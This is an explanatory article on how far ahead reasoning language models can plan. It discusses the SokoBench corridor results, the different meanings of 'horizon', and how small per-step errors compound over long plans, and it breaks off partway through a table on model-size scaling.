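# How far ahead reasoning models can plan

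## What does it mean for a model to plan many moves ahead?

Planning, in artificial intelligence, means finding a sequence of actions that turns a given starting situation into a desired one. Researchers have worked on it since at least the early 1970s, mostly with conventional search programs. More recently they have also tested large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, with conflicting results. *SokoBench* (Monti, Nicolini and colleagues, 2026) found that accuracy dropped once a puzzle needed more than about 25 moves, while *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* (Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp, 2025) reported valid plans of several hundred steps. The conflict is partly about what the models can do and partly due to the phrase "planning ahead", which covers several different abilities.

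### A small problem, worked through

A planning problem consists of an initial state, a set of legal moves and a goal. A state is a full description of the puzzle at one moment. *Efficient Lookahead Encoding and Abstracted Width for Learning General Policies* (Aichmüller, Ståhlberg and colleagues, 2026) sets out the standard formal version, in which a state is a set of simple facts such as "C is on A". Every move has a precondition (facts that must hold beforehand) and an effect (facts that it adds or deletes). A state is a goal state if it contains all the goal facts, whatever else it contains. A plan is a sequence of moves, each legal when it is made, that leads from the initial state to a goal state.

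Take three blocks on a table. Block C sits on block A, and block B stands alone. Blocks move one at a time, and a block can move only if nothing is on top of it. The goal is a tower with A on B and B on C. At the start three moves are legal: C to the table, C onto B, or B onto C. Putting B onto C looks attractive, because it makes half of the goal true at once. It also buries A under two blocks, and A has to come out. The plan that works goes as follows:

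1. Move C to the table, so that all three blocks stand on it.
2. Move B onto C.
3. Move A onto B.

Each of the three blocks has to move at least once, so no plan can be shorter than three moves, and the required plan length is three. Someone who started by putting B on C could still recover by taking B off, taking C off and then building the tower, for a total of five moves. The puzzle's branching factor is the number of legal moves at a typical state. There are three legal moves at the start and six once all the blocks are on the table.

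### How a language model produces a plan

A language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. It produces each token in one forward pass, a single run of the network from input to output, then adds the token to the text and runs again. Developers train reasoning models to write out their working at length, in a chain of thought, before they answer. *Extracting Search Trees from LLM Reasoning Traces Reveals Myopic Planning* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes how this working can run to thousands of tokens in models such as DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's o1, and often includes explicit deliberation over possible futures. Companies with proprietary models return only summaries of the working, so Chen and colleagues could analyse it for just 14 of the 27 models in their tournament.

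A model can look ahead in its chain of thought by trying out a move, writing down the state that would follow, and rejecting the move if that state looks bad. It can also do some of this work inside a forward pass, without leaving a written trace. Researchers call this latent planning.

The model also has to use its chain of thought to track the state, meaning exactly where everything stands after each move. In the blocks puzzle, step 3 makes sense only to a solver that has kept track of steps 1 and 2. Monti and colleagues, like many experimenters, ask for the whole solution at once, with no external memory and no feedback between moves. If the model gets the board wrong at move 10, the error therefore carries into move 11 unless the model catches it unaided.

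### Four quantities that share one name

Researchers use "horizon" to mean several different things. In *The Horizon Gap*, a survey of 1,547 papers on AI agents that carry out long tasks, Chen, Wang and Qu (2026) complain that authors confuse the number of steps in a task with the amount of text a model can attend to at once, and confuse both with whether a system remembers anything from one step or session to the next. They define the horizon as a property of the task, namely the number of sequential decisions or actions needed to complete it. The "time horizon" instead measures tasks by how many minutes or hours they take a human, and no fixed rate converts that time into moves. For puzzles, four quantities need separate names.

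A puzzle's required plan length is the number of moves in the shortest plan that reaches the goal. That plan can be long even when it involves no real choices. Monti and colleagues built their test from Sokoban, a game in which the player pushes boxes around a warehouse onto marked squares. They reduced it to a corridor one square wide, with the player at one end, the goal at the other and a single box in between. Their corridors range from 5 to 100 squares, and the player solves each one by moving in the same direction throughout. A model's planning horizon is the longest required plan length at which it still succeeds at a stated rate under stated conditions.

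The number of steps a model can execute without error is separate from how far ahead it can plan, because a model can fail to carry out a plan it has been given. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, define planning as deciding what steps to take and in what order, and execution as carrying them out. To measure execution alone, they gave models a dictionary that assigns a whole number between −99 and 99 to each of a set of common five-letter words. Each turn, they gave the model more words, and it had to keep a running total of the matching numbers. The words serve as the plan, so the model does not have to work one out, and the task can be made as long as the experimenter likes. Step accuracy is the share of single updates that are right, even if the total before the update was already wrong. Task accuracy is the share of runs with no mistake up to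 a given step. Sinha and colleagues define the "horizon length" as the first step at which task accuracy drops below a chosen rate, normally 50%.

Search depth is the number of moves ahead that a model explores while choosing its next move. Chen and colleagues studied search trees in four-in-a-row, a two-player game on a board of four rows and nine columns in which the first player to line up four pieces wins. They count depth in plies, where one ply is one move by one player, and measure the deepest line of play in the model's written reasoning. Breadth is the number of different first moves the model considers. An empty board allows 36 first moves, 1,260 ways to play the first two plies and about 1.4 million ways to play the first four. A player has to follow some of those lines to foresee a forced win, even though it submits only the coordinates of one square.

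Latent planning depth is the number of steps a model can look ahead within a forward pass. *The Depth Ceiling* (Xu, Jettkant and Ruis, 2026) measures it with a star-shaped graph, in which several paths of equal length run outward from a central node. The model is told which node at the far end of a path is the target. However long the paths are, it must answer with only the first node on the path to the target, without writing out any steps. The paths look alike from the centre, so the model can beat guessing only by tracing the connection between the target and the centre. If each path has two nodes, the answer is the target's neighbour and needs no lookahead, so Xu and colleagues start at three. They also switched off hidden reasoning in GPT-5.4, a 2026 OpenAI model, so that it could not work through the steps before answering.

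A task can be high on one of these measures and low on another. The 100-square corridor requires a long plan but almost no search. The star graph requires only a one-word answer, but a model may be unable to solve it without space to write out its reasoning. Failure on the running total doesn't show whether a model could have found the plan, because the task doesn't require finding one.

### Branching, dead ends and moves that cannot be undone

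Length matters less by itself than in combination with choice. If every state offers b legal moves and the goal is d moves away, a blind search, one with no hint about which moves are promising, faces about b^d sequences. At d = 25 the growth looks like this:

| Branching factor b | Sequences of 25 moves | Time at a million sequences a second |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | none to speak of |
| 2 | 33,554,432 | 34 seconds |
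| 3 | 847,288,609,443 | just under 10 days |

"A 25-move puzzle" can thus mean a trivial search or a very large one. The formula also overstates the work in many puzzles, because different sequences often lead to the same state, and a program that keeps a record of visited states can avoid searching them again. In the Tower of Hanoi, the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, using a third peg as a spare. Only one disk can move at a time, and a larger disk can never sit on a smaller one. With ten disks, the shortest plan takes 1,023 moves, and each state allows two or three moves. The number of possible sequences of that length is astronomical, but the disks have only 3^10, or 59,049, arrangements. No search is needed by anyone who knows the recipe, which is to shift the nine smaller disks to the spare peg, move the largest disk, and then shift the nine back on top of it.

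In *Recurrent Reasoning on Symbolic Puzzles with Sequence Models*, Mannem, Mahjabin and colleagues (2026) worked out length and branching for four puzzles that researchers often give to language models: the Tower of Hanoi, a Blocks World with three stacks, Checkers Jumping, and River Crossing. In Checkers Jumping, a row of red pieces and a row of blue pieces swap sides across a single gap. In River Crossing, pairs of people share a boat under rules about who may be left with whom. N is the number of disks in the Tower of Hanoi, blocks in Blocks World, pieces on each side in Checkers Jumping, or pairs in River Crossing.

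| Puzzle | How the shortest plan grows | Moves at N = 10 | Choices at a typical state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tower of Hanoi | 2^N − 1 | 1,023 | 2 or 3 |
| Checkers Jumping | (N + 1)^2 − 1 | 120 | 1 to 3 |
| Blocks World | roughly in proportion to N | about 8 (average in their set) | at most 6 |
| River Crossing | depends on the size of the boat | about 7 (average in their set) | up to 175 boatloads to consider at N = 5 |

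A chart that plots accuracy against N for all four puzzles would put a plan of seven crossings beside one of 1,023 disk moves. River Crossing takes few moves but offers many options at each one. Many of the possible boatloads break the rules, so the solver has to check each against everyone on both banks.

Some puzzles also contain dead ends, states from which no sequence of legal moves reaches the goal. Dead ends can arise only where some move is irreversible. Blocks World has none, so a bad move there only adds extra moves. In Sokoban the player can push a box but never pull it, so a box pushed into the wrong corner stays there. Several pushes can make a crowded level unsolvable, even if its solution is short, whereas no push in the corridor of Monti and colleagues can do so. In Spanner, a standard competition puzzle that Aichmüller and colleagues describe, an agent walks one way along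 a path to tighten nuts with spanners that each work once. An agent that walks past a spanner it will need can no longer reach the goal, but may not discover this until the last nut. Dead ends like these increase how far ahead a model must look to make a single choice, even between only two moves.

It is hard to tell from a puzzle's description how much each feature adds to its difficulty. Childsnack, a puzzle about making and serving sandwiches to children, some of them allergic to gluten, has 47 million legal first moves in the largest instance that Aichmüller and colleagues examined, and listing them took up to ten minutes. In Sokoban, the branching factor hardly changes as levels grow. Yet their learned policies, which use graph neural networks and no language model, solved 64 of 90 Childsnack instances and only 13 of 90 in Sokoban. The researchers attribute Sokoban's difficulty to the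 complex long-term consequences of single moves. The same method solved all 90 Spanner instances despite the trap, which a solver can avoid by picking up every spanner on the way. Childsnack also has a simple rule (serve the allergic children first), but Sokoban has no comparable one. Irreversible moves probably cause the most difficulty when no general rule separates the safe ones from those that make the puzzle unsolvable.

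### What counts as success

Satisficing planning accepts any valid plan, while optimal planning requires a shortest one. The five-move recovery in the blocks puzzle is valid but not the shortest, so it meets only the satisficing standard. In a Blocks World with enough room on the table, a solver can always take every block down and then build the goal from the bottom up, using at most two moves per block. Corrêa and colleagues found that Gemini 3.1 Pro, a Google model from 2026, often does this. This method produces correct plans of any length with hardly any lookahead, so a long valid plan is not in itself evidence of deep search. Finding a shortest plan requires working out which blocks can stay where they are and which moves can serve two purposes.

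Most formal tests use the Planning Domain Definition Language, or PDDL. A PDDL problem has two files. The domain file lists the types of object, their possible relations and the actions, for example that a truck can drive between connected cities. The task file names the objects, the initial state and the goal, such as a truck in Paris with a package due in London. A classical planner is a conventional search program that reads both files and looks for a plan. *Analysis of Optimality of Large Language Models on Planning Problems* (2026) describes LAMA, a common baseline, as a satisficing planner, designed to trade optimality for speed. Because the notation is exact, a program can also check a plan from any source step by step.

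The studies that seem to disagree use different scoring rules. Corrêa and colleagues accept any plan that passes such a checker. Monti and colleagues accept only the exact shortest sequence, which is unique in a corridor, so an answer with one extra step scores the same as a completely wrong one.

Outside help changes the meaning of a result even more. Corrêa and colleagues ran their models without tools. In one of Monti and colleagues' setups, the model solved the puzzle alone, and in the other it wrote the puzzle out in PDDL and passed it to a classical planner. A correct 80-move answer from the second setup would show that the model had described the corridor accurately, but the planner would have planned the moves. A model allowed to run code could also leave the planning to a search program, which takes only a few lines to write for a small puzzle.

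### A ceiling or a slope

The claim that reasoning models cannot plan far ahead has a strong and a weak form. The strong form is that a model can anticipate only up to a fixed number of moves. Monti and colleagues lean toward this form when they write of "a fundamental constraint on forward planning capacity" and suspect limits in the architecture that longer reasoning might not overcome. If they are right, models should start to fail at a similar number of moves in puzzles that differ in other respects, and better accuracy on single steps should barely change that number.

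The weak form holds only that reliability falls as plans grow longer. A model that gets 98% of steps right, makes errors at random and never corrects them would complete 34 steps about half the time and 5 steps about 90% of the time. Its "horizon" is then 34 or 5 depending on the success rate required, and neither number is a hard limit on how far it can plan. If step accuracy rose to 99.8%, the model would complete about 346 steps half the time. Both forms predict that accuracy will decline with length, so a falling curve alone is not enough to distinguish them. Experimenters can do so by testing whether the drop shifts when they change the branching, the step accuracy or the room for written working while keeping the required plan length fixed.

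## Do reasoning models fail once the goal is more than 25 moves away?

The figure of 25 moves comes from *SokoBench* (Monti et al., preprint January 2026, later published in *Transactions on Machine Learning Research*). Monti and colleagues gave three reasoning models from 2025 a puzzle with only one sensible route, and the models became unreliable as the route grew longer. However, the puzzle mostly tests whether a model can count, so the result is weak evidence about how far ahead a model can plan.

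### One box in a corridor

Sokoban (Japanese for "warehouse keeper") is a puzzle that the company Thinking Rabbit developed in 1982. The player can push only one box at a time, and only into an empty square, according to *Sokoban Optimization*, which describes the game as a computing problem.

In general, the game is PSPACE-complete, which means roughly that it is as hard as any problem a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory. Monti and colleagues removed almost everything that makes the game difficult, because they wanted a puzzle they could lengthen without changing anything else.

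What remains is the one-box corridor, which the model receives as text, with # for a wall, @ for the player, $ for the box and a full stop for the goal. A corridor with 12 floor squares might look like this:

```
##############
#@   $      .#
##############
```

The player starts in square 1, the box is in square 5 and the goal is square 12. The player takes three steps to reach the box and then pushes it seven squares, finishing in square 11, so the answer is "right" ten times. The box's starting point doesn't change the answer, because each extra step before reaching the box means one push fewer. The only other legal move is a step back toward the start, which never helps.

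A solver can therefore find the answer without playing the game, by counting the squares, subtracting two and writing the letter R that many times. A person at a keyboard wouldn't need to count, because they could hold down the arrow key until the box hit the wall. The models had no such feedback and had to commit to an exact number of moves in advance.

### How the test worked

The researchers built corridors of 20 lengths, from 5 to 100 in steps of 5, and rotated each into four orientations, making 80 maps. They gave each model every map eight times, for 32 answers per length and 640 in all. Two of the models were DeepSeek R1 and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b. The third is named as GPT-5-mini in the results but as GPT-5 in the description of the setup.

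The prompt contained instructions, a key to the symbols and one solved example. The OpenAI models ran at medium reasoning effort, their default setting, with a combined limit of 32,768 tokens for the reasoning and the answer.

Monti and colleagues use corridor length and number of moves almost interchangeably, although the plan is one or two moves shorter than the corridor, depending on whether the length includes the player's own square. This difference hardly affects their main claim, which is approximate. They put the limit at 25 moves in the abstract and at 25 to 30 in the conclusion, and 25 and 30 are neighbouring points on their scale.

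Besides the exact-match score, the researchers used two more forgiving measures. Prefix accuracy is the share of the correct moves that the answer contains, but an answer that is too long scores zero. Manhattan distance is the number of squares between the goal and the player's final position, calculated as if there were no walls or box in the way. In the 12-square corridor the measures work out as follows:

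| Answer | Exact match | Prefix accuracy | Distance from goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 moves right | wrong | 0.9 | 2 |
| 10 moves right | correct | 1 | 1 |
| 11 moves right | wrong | 0 | 0 |
| 12 moves right | wrong | 0 | 1 |

All the correct moves are identical, so an answer that always moves in the right direction can be wrong only in its length. The additional measures give limited information about the size of that error. An answer with one extra move gets the same prefix accuracy as one with fifty, and an answer with two extra moves gets the same distance as a perfect one.

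### Where accuracy fell

Broadly, each model did well on short corridors, got rapidly worse over a middle range, and failed completely on long ones. These ranges differed between the three models, so the figure of 25 moves is a rough summary of their accuracy curves.

The curves also had bumps. GPT-5-mini did unexpectedly well on corridors about 50 squares long, and DeepSeek R1 improved somewhere in the middle of the range. Monti and colleagues suspect that GPT-5-mini had memorised something, but they could not check this without access to the model's internals. A recovery at about 50 squares is hard to reconcile with the idea that the model cannot plan more than 25 or 30 moves ahead and also, as the researchers acknowledge, with the idea that small errors pile up at a steady rate.

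Prefix accuracy fell much as exact accuracy did. It would have stayed close to 1 if the models had usually stopped one or two moves short, so many answers must have been too long, much too short or missing.

The models did not give up early. Earlier puzzle experiments by Shojaee and colleagues had found that models write less once a problem passes a certain difficulty, but here the working kept getting longer. The researchers fitted a straight line to the number of tokens each model used:

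| Model | Extra tokens per extra square, correct answers | Extra tokens per extra square, wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1 | 51.1 | 86.3 |
| GPT-5-mini | 29.8 | 55.2 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 39.4 | 85.9 |

These lines fit loosely, with corridor length explaining 35% to 62% of the variation in token count among correct answers and at most 25% among wrong ones. Wrong answers varied far more in length, which the researchers take as a sign that a model can go wrong in many ways.

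The models often hit the token cap on long corridors, even though it should have left plenty of room. Based on the tokens DeepSeek R1 used for correct answers, going from 5 squares to 100 would add fewer than 5,000 tokens, although most of those answers were for corridors shorter than 50 squares. When the researchers read the models' working, they found that the main cause was looping, where a model repeated the same move or piece of reasoning until it ran out of tokens. They interpret this as the model wandering aimlessly because it keeps no record of where it has been.

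A more mundane explanation is that language models have trouble with repetition itself. *Copying Under Repetition* (2026) tested models on copying strings of characters, which requires no exploration or planning. Leading models copied random strings accurately but failed on strings that repeated a single character, because the surrounding text doesn't show how much of the string is left. On strings of 300 identical characters, Alibaba's Qwen3.5 sometimes wrote too many characters, too few or none at all. Across all lengths, it gave 69 empty replies on strings of identical characters, 43 on moderately repetitive strings and none on random ones.

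A corridor's solution is also a string of identical letters that has to stop in the right place. The comparison is imperfect because Qwen3.5 ran with its reasoning switched off and the corridor answers had commas between the letters. Still, looping is weaker evidence of bad search if similar failures occur in a pure copying task.

### Handing the planning to a program

The second experiment comes closer to separating planning from counting. Monti and colleagues gave the model a classical planner and a human-written PDDL domain file, so the model had to write only the task file for each corridor. A checking program reported any errors in the file, and the planner then had up to 60 seconds to find the shortest plan. The system stopped after three failed attempts.

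Only GPT-5-mini could use this setup reliably. DeepSeek R1, Gemini 2.5 Flash Preview and Claude 3.5 Haiku were among the models that failed in preliminary tests. The failing models typically used the tools clumsily, wrote incoherent PDDL even for simple puzzles, or could not stop calling the tools. Because the runs were expensive, the researchers gave GPT-5-mini each map four times instead of eight, for a total of 320 runs.

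A classical planner can easily solve a corridor of 100 squares, so it should have removed the model's difficulty if that difficulty lay in finding the plan. With the planner, accuracy still declined, though more slowly and without the sharp peak near 50, and the researchers describe the average improvement as slight.

GPT-5-mini made syntax errors in only 7 of the 320 runs, about 2%. The other failures came from files that were valid PDDL but described the wrong puzzle. In many of them, the resulting plan moved the player in the right direction but stopped before the box reached the goal. For example, if a model describes a 50-square corridor as having 47 squares, the planner will return a 45-move plan that is correct for 47 squares but too short for the actual corridor.

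This is good evidence that misjudging the corridor's length was a large part of the problem, at least for GPT-5-mini. It doesn't show exactly how large, because writing a task file removes some sources of error but adds others, so the gap between the two accuracy curves doesn't isolate how much planning contributed.

### Planning or counting?

The four orientations also test whether models fail because of a limit on how many moves ahead they can anticipate. Such a limit should affect horizontal and vertical corridors equally, because turning a corridor on its side changes the text but not the number of moves or the available choices. A horizontal corridor has all its floor squares on one line, while a vertical one has a separate line for each square. Yet Monti and colleagues found that models struggled with vertical corridors, and that GPT-5-mini still did when it had the planner. They suggest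 that the many line breaks may be the cause.

They also accept that counting is the main obstacle. They explain that a model has a small chance of losing count at each square, and that these chances compound over the length of the corridor. They compare this to the well-known trouble chatbots had counting the r's in "strawberry", and cite research showing that models count rare characters such as # less accurately than common ones.

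Part of the difficulty may come from the way models receive text. Because a single token can stand for several characters, a row of 14 wall symbols may not reach the model as 14 separate items. *SyntaxBench* (2026), a set of tests on individual characters, found that how a string divides into tokens strongly affected how well models counted its characters. Letting the models reason first improved results on some tasks and worsened them on others. CharBench, an earlier benchmark mentioned by Monti and colleagues, attributed errors less to tokens and more to the length of the word and the size of the count. Under either explanation, a model could fail on a long corridor even if it had no difficulty planning.

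Long chains of steps do not always cause errors when no counting is needed. *The Logic Chain Breaking Point* (2026) tested whether sixteen models could follow a series of implications (if A then B, if B then C) from a starting fact to a target. As in the corridor test, each step depends on the one before. Most of the models stayed at or near perfect accuracy up to 64 steps. At 128 steps, gpt-oss-20b, a smaller relative of the gpt-oss-120b that failed on long corridors, made no errors, but this result excludes two trials in which its answer was cut off at the length limit. The corridor test would have counted those as failures. Some of the other reasoning models got worse at 128 steps, but all five of the models trained to follow instructions without long reasoning got every chain of that length right.

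These results show that dozens of dependent steps are not enough on their own to make a model of this kind fail, but not that the models can plan 128 moves ahead, because following a chain of implications is execution rather than planning. The chain states where each step leads, whereas the squares in the middle of a corridor all look alike.

In some answers, the player ended up on the goal square, where the box should have been. Monti and colleagues interpret this error as a sign that models ignore the rules of the game. However, a model that understood the rules perfectly but miscounted and added one extra move would make the same error, as the 11-move answer in the table shows.

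Monti and colleagues propose numbering the rows and columns of the grid, so that the model no longer has to count but the plan stays the same length. If accuracy on 50-move corridors then recovered, the original limit would have had little to do with looking ahead. *Lost in the Grid* (2026), a study of models that read images, includes an example in which coordinates helped. Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking was shown a picture of a Sokoban level and identified the right object but placed it one row off. When the picture included a ruler with coordinates, the model gave the correct square. This is a single example and uses a picture instead of text, so it shows only that the idea is worth trying.

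Another option is to ask the same models only how many squares the corridor has. *A minimal probe of task modeling in language models* (2026) uses a similar test, in which a model sees a list of identical letters and replies with a single number. The list grows one letter at a time, from one letter to a maximum of 3,000. If a model began to miscount at the same lengths at which it failed on the corridors, counting errors would explain most of the failures without a planning limit. Monti and colleagues report neither experiment.

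### What changed between the preprint and the journal

The preprint and journal versions of *SokoBench* report the same drop in performance beyond 25 moves, but their abstracts explain it differently. In the preprint, Monti and colleagues attribute it to a "fundamental constraint" on planning. The journal version instead cites "non-recoverable error accumulation under single-pass autoregressive decoding", meaning that the model writes its answer one token at a time and cannot repair a mistake.

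Monti and colleagues also changed their conclusion from the experiment with the planner. In the preprint, they wrote that the modest improvement suggested "inherent architectural limitations". In the journal version, they refer instead to "character level counting and long yet simple state tracking". Anyone who cites *SokoBench* as proof of a planning ceiling is therefore relying on an interpretation that no longer appears in the published abstract.

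The new wording fits the evidence better, although "non-recoverable" is still a strong claim. According to *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument* (2026), the usual formula for compounding errors assumes that every step carries the same independent risk of a mistake and that no mistake is ever repaired. But a reasoning model can count a corridor twice in its chain of thought and correct itself before it answers. Monti and colleagues did not measure how often this happened, so they cannot say how many errors were beyond repair.

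Both abstracts also describe the puzzle as a way to "isolate long-horizon planning from state persistence" (the need to remember where everything is). This is hard to accept, because the researchers removed every real choice from the game, which left very little planning to isolate. They also attribute the models' failures to losing track of the corridor's length.

The researchers are more cautious when they discuss limitations. They treat the corridors mainly as a sanity check and warn that success or failure on them may not carry over to more complex problems. They note that pretraining data could have included similar puzzles, and that the companies running the models may change them without notice. They plan further tests with obstacles, branching routes and dead ends.

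The results are also getting old. All three models date from 2025, and the two from OpenAI ran at medium effort. As of December 2026, nobody appears to have published a rerun with newer models, although the 80 maps are freely available.

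## How do small errors at each step limit a long plan?

Small errors at each step can make a reasoning model fail at around 25 moves, even if it has no fixed limit on how far it plans. If it gets each step wrong 2.7% of the time and never recovers, it will complete a 25-step task only about half the time. Monti and colleagues eventually explained their corridor results in roughly this way. Some critics have used the same arithmetic to argue that language models are bound to fail on long outputs, while Sinha and colleagues use it to argue that small improvements can let models complete much longer tasks.

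### The simplest model of compounding errors

Suppose that a model carries out each step correctly with probability p, that the steps are independent of each other, and that a single mistake ruins the attempt. The chance of getting two steps right is p × p, and the chance of getting H steps right is p^H. To find the length at which the model succeeds at a chosen rate s, set p^H equal to s and take the logarithm of both sides. This gives H × ln(p) = ln(s), and therefore:

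H = ln(s) / ln(p)

With p = 0.99 and s = 0.5, H is −0.693 divided by −0.01005, or about 69 steps. Other values, rounded to whole steps, are as follows:

| Step accuracy p | Steps at 90% success | Steps at 80% | Steps at 50% | Steps at 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.973 | 4 | 8 | 25 | 84 |
| 0.99 | 10 | 22 | 69 | 229 |
| 0.999 | 105 | 223 | 693 | 2,301 |

The "limit" in the first row is 4, 25 or 84 steps, depending on the success rate required. The 26th step is no harder than the first, but each added step lowers the chance of completing the whole plan by the same proportion, so doubling the length squares the success rate. A model that completes 25 steps half the time completes 50 steps a quarter of the time and 100 steps about 6% of the time.

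Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, applied this formula to AI agents working on software tasks, measuring task length by the minutes a human would need instead of the number of steps. If the chance of failure per minute is constant, each agent has a half-life, which is the task length at which it succeeds 50% of the time. The length at which it succeeds 80% of the time should be about a third of the half-life, and the length for 99% success about a seventieth.

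*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), from METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, found that the task lengths models could handle at 80% success were four to six times shorter than at 50%. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, then the best model, reached 59 minutes at 50% success and 15 minutes at 80%, a ratio of a quarter instead of the third that the formula predicts. The formula gets the general pattern right but somewhat underestimates the gap.

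In the table, raising step accuracy from 0.99 to 0.999 adds less than one percentage point but makes the achievable length ten times longer. When p is close to 1, the length at 50% success is approximately 0.693 / (1 − p), so halving the error rate doubles the length. Sinha and colleagues point out that length can therefore keep growing exponentially while gains in step accuracy shrink. Doubling the length from 64 steps to 128 requires raising step accuracy from 98.9% to 99.5%, and doubling it again requires only about another quarter of a percentage point. Either gain would barely change scores on a benchmark of short questions.

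### Carrying out a plan that someone else supplies

The formula applies to any task with many steps, including one that requires no planning. In September 2025, Sinha and colleagues tested models on such a task, the running total described earlier, in which the prompt supplies both the plan and the knowledge required.

Models from two families, Qwen3 (4 to 32 billion parameters) and Gemma 3 (4 to 27 billion), first received one word per turn and had to reply immediately with the new total, without writing any working. All but the smallest model in each family were almost perfect on the first turn. But the chance that the best model, Qwen3-32B, had made no errors fell below 50% within 15 turns. If its error rate were constant, its accuracy per step would be at most about 95.5%, which is too low to match its nearly perfect start. Direct measurements confirmed that accuracy on individual turns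 fell as the run went on.

Larger models lasted for more turns, even though medium-sized ones could already do a single step. When tested on each part of the task separately, models were almost perfect at looking up values and at adding two numbers. Their accuracy slowly declined when they had to keep a running total of numbers given to them directly, and it declined faster when they also had to look up the numbers. The main difficulty therefore seems to be state tracking, particularly when the model has to do something else at the same time.

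### How a model's past errors lead to new ones

Accuracy might fall during a run because the conversation gets longer or because it fills up with the model's own mistakes. To separate these explanations, Sinha and colleagues replaced the model's earlier answers with artificial ones, controlled what share of them were wrong, and measured accuracy at turn 100.

When the whole history was correct, smaller models were less accurate at turn 100 than at the start, which suggests that length alone lowers accuracy somewhat. The largest models without reasoning (Kimi K2, DeepSeek-V3 and a Qwen3 model with 235 billion parameters) remained almost perfect. When the researchers added wrong answers to the history, accuracy fell further, including for the largest models. The researchers scored each update separately, so wrong totals carried forward from earlier turns can't fully explain the drop.

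The researchers call this self-conditioning. They suggest it happens because models are trained to predict the likely continuation of a text, and a list full of wrong totals will probably continue with another wrong total. The first error makes the next more likely, which violates the simple formula's assumption that errors are independent.

Qwen3 models did not show this effect with reasoning switched on. They were about equally accurate at turn 100 whatever the error rate in the history, even when every earlier answer was wrong. One possible reason is that reinforcement learning, which rewards correct answers, makes a model less likely to continue a pattern. Another is that the software deletes the reasoning from earlier turns, so the model approaches each turn afresh. The experiment doesn't show which of these matters more.

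Other remedies were less effective or worked only under special conditions:

- Asking Gemma 3 models to think step by step did not stop self-conditioning, although the researchers had to fabricate the earlier working for this test, which makes it harder to interpret.
- Telling models to recheck their earlier totals gave Gemma 3 an early boost but used up its available text length sooner. Qwen3 reasoning models hardly improved, and sometimes made arithmetic errors in the check itself.
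- Showing the model only its most recent turns helped considerably. This works because the latest total contains everything needed for the next step, which is not true of many tasks.

Something similar may happen in more realistic tasks. The researchers read annotated failures by AI agents and judged that about 20% of those on GAIA (general assistant tasks), 33% on WebShop (online shopping) and 48% on ALFWorld (household tasks in a text-based world) resembled self-conditioning. They acknowledge that deciding which steps are correct in such tasks is partly subjective, so these figures are much weaker evidence than the controlled experiment.

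### How many steps models can execute in one answer

Sinha and colleagues then gave models a whole list of words at once and found the longest list each could add up with at least 80% accuracy. Without written working, even DeepSeek-V3, with 670 billion parameters, failed at four words, and none of the large models managed more than six. DeepSeek-R1, the reasoning version of DeepSeek-V3, could add up more than 100. The table below shows the results for four leading reasoning models of 2025. The last column gives the constant error rate that would produce each length, calculated from the formula with s = 0.8.

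| Model | Longest list at 80% accuracy | Equivalent error rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 2,176 words | 1 in about 9,750 steps |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 432 words | 1 in about 1,940 steps |
| Grok 4 | 384 words | 1 in about 1,720 steps |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 120 words | 1 in about 540 steps |

GPT-5's list was 18 times as long as Gemini 2.5 Pro's, but their equivalent step accuracies are both very high, at 99.99% and 99.81%.

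These lengths are approximate, because the researchers tried only 20 to 50 lists on each leading model. Numbers can also be added in any order, so a model could in principle add many of them in parallel. The researchers therefore repeated the test with chains of 2 × 2 matrices, where the order matters. The models could not multiply even two matrices without working through intermediate steps, but reasoning again let them handle much longer chains.

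GPT-5's 2,176 steps show that the best models of 2025 could carry out far more than 25 or 30 steps in a single answer, at least when they knew what to do. The result doesn't measure how far ahead GPT-5 can plan, because no model in the table had to find a plan.

How the steps were divided into turns also mattered. When the researchers kept the total number of steps fixed, Qwen3-32B did worse with many short turns. Gemma 3 12B did best with very short or very long turns and badly with those in between. The formula p^H would give the same result for all these arrangements.

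### Comparing the formula with measured curves

If errors compound at a constant rate, success plotted on a logarithmic axis against solution length should form a straight line. Ramezanali, Vazifeh and Santi (2025), in *seqBench*, found roughly this pattern in a maze puzzle. In their main test, a character called Bob must reach Alice through a 40-by-40 grid of rooms, collecting keys to locked doors on the way. The prompt describes the maze in sentences, such as "Room A1 and B1 are connected by an open door." The maze has no loops, so only one route joins any two rooms. The researchers used 40 mazes at each solution length, with five attempts per maze, and accepted only answers that exactly matched the shortest solution.

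The researchers fitted the curve P(L) = exp(−L / L0), where L is the number of actions in the solution and L0 is a constant for each model. This is p^H in another notation, with L0 equal to −1/ln(p). L0 was 85.7 for Gemini 2.5 Flash, which corresponds to a step accuracy of 98.8% and 50% success at about 59 actions. For the much smaller Llama-3.2-3B, L0 was 1.6, which corresponds to a step accuracy of 54% and 50% success at about one action. The success rate of GPT-5, which came out while the researchers were finishing the paper, declined in the same general way.

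The curve that Ramezanali and colleagues fitted falls from the first action, and L0 is the length at which success reaches 37%. It therefore has no threshold, although they write that accuracy "collapses exponentially beyond a model-specific logical depth". The curve is also approximate. For solutions of 40 to 60 actions, it predicts that Gemini 2.5 Flash will succeed 50% to 63% of the time, but the model succeeded more than 70% of the time in a separate experiment at those lengths.

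That experiment also shows that a model's step accuracy varies with the problem. When the researchers added as many irrelevant facts as relevant ones to the prompt, while keeping the range of solution lengths the same, Gemini 2.5 Flash's success rate fell to about 20%. For a 50-action solution, that drop would be equivalent to the error rate per action rising from about 0.7% to 3.2%. Adding more locked doors also reduced success.

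Laber, Shafi and colleagues (2026) tested how the decline depends on model size in *Scaling of Capability and Efficiency at Inference Time in Large Reasoning Models*. They gave four simple tasks to five DeepSeek-R1-Distill models, which are smaller models trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1. The tasks were to add up a list of numbers, check whether brackets match, decide whether a string contains an even number of ones, and find the item at a given position in a list. The inputs ranged from 2 to 500 items, with 100 examples of each size.

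Their curve was also exponential, but it levelled off at a floor instead of falling to zero. A floor is necessary because a model that guesses on a yes-or-no question will be right half the time. They measured capability by the decay scale, which plays the same role as L0. In the addition task it behaved as follows:

| Parameters | Decay scale for addition |
|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 26 |
| 7 billion | 67 |
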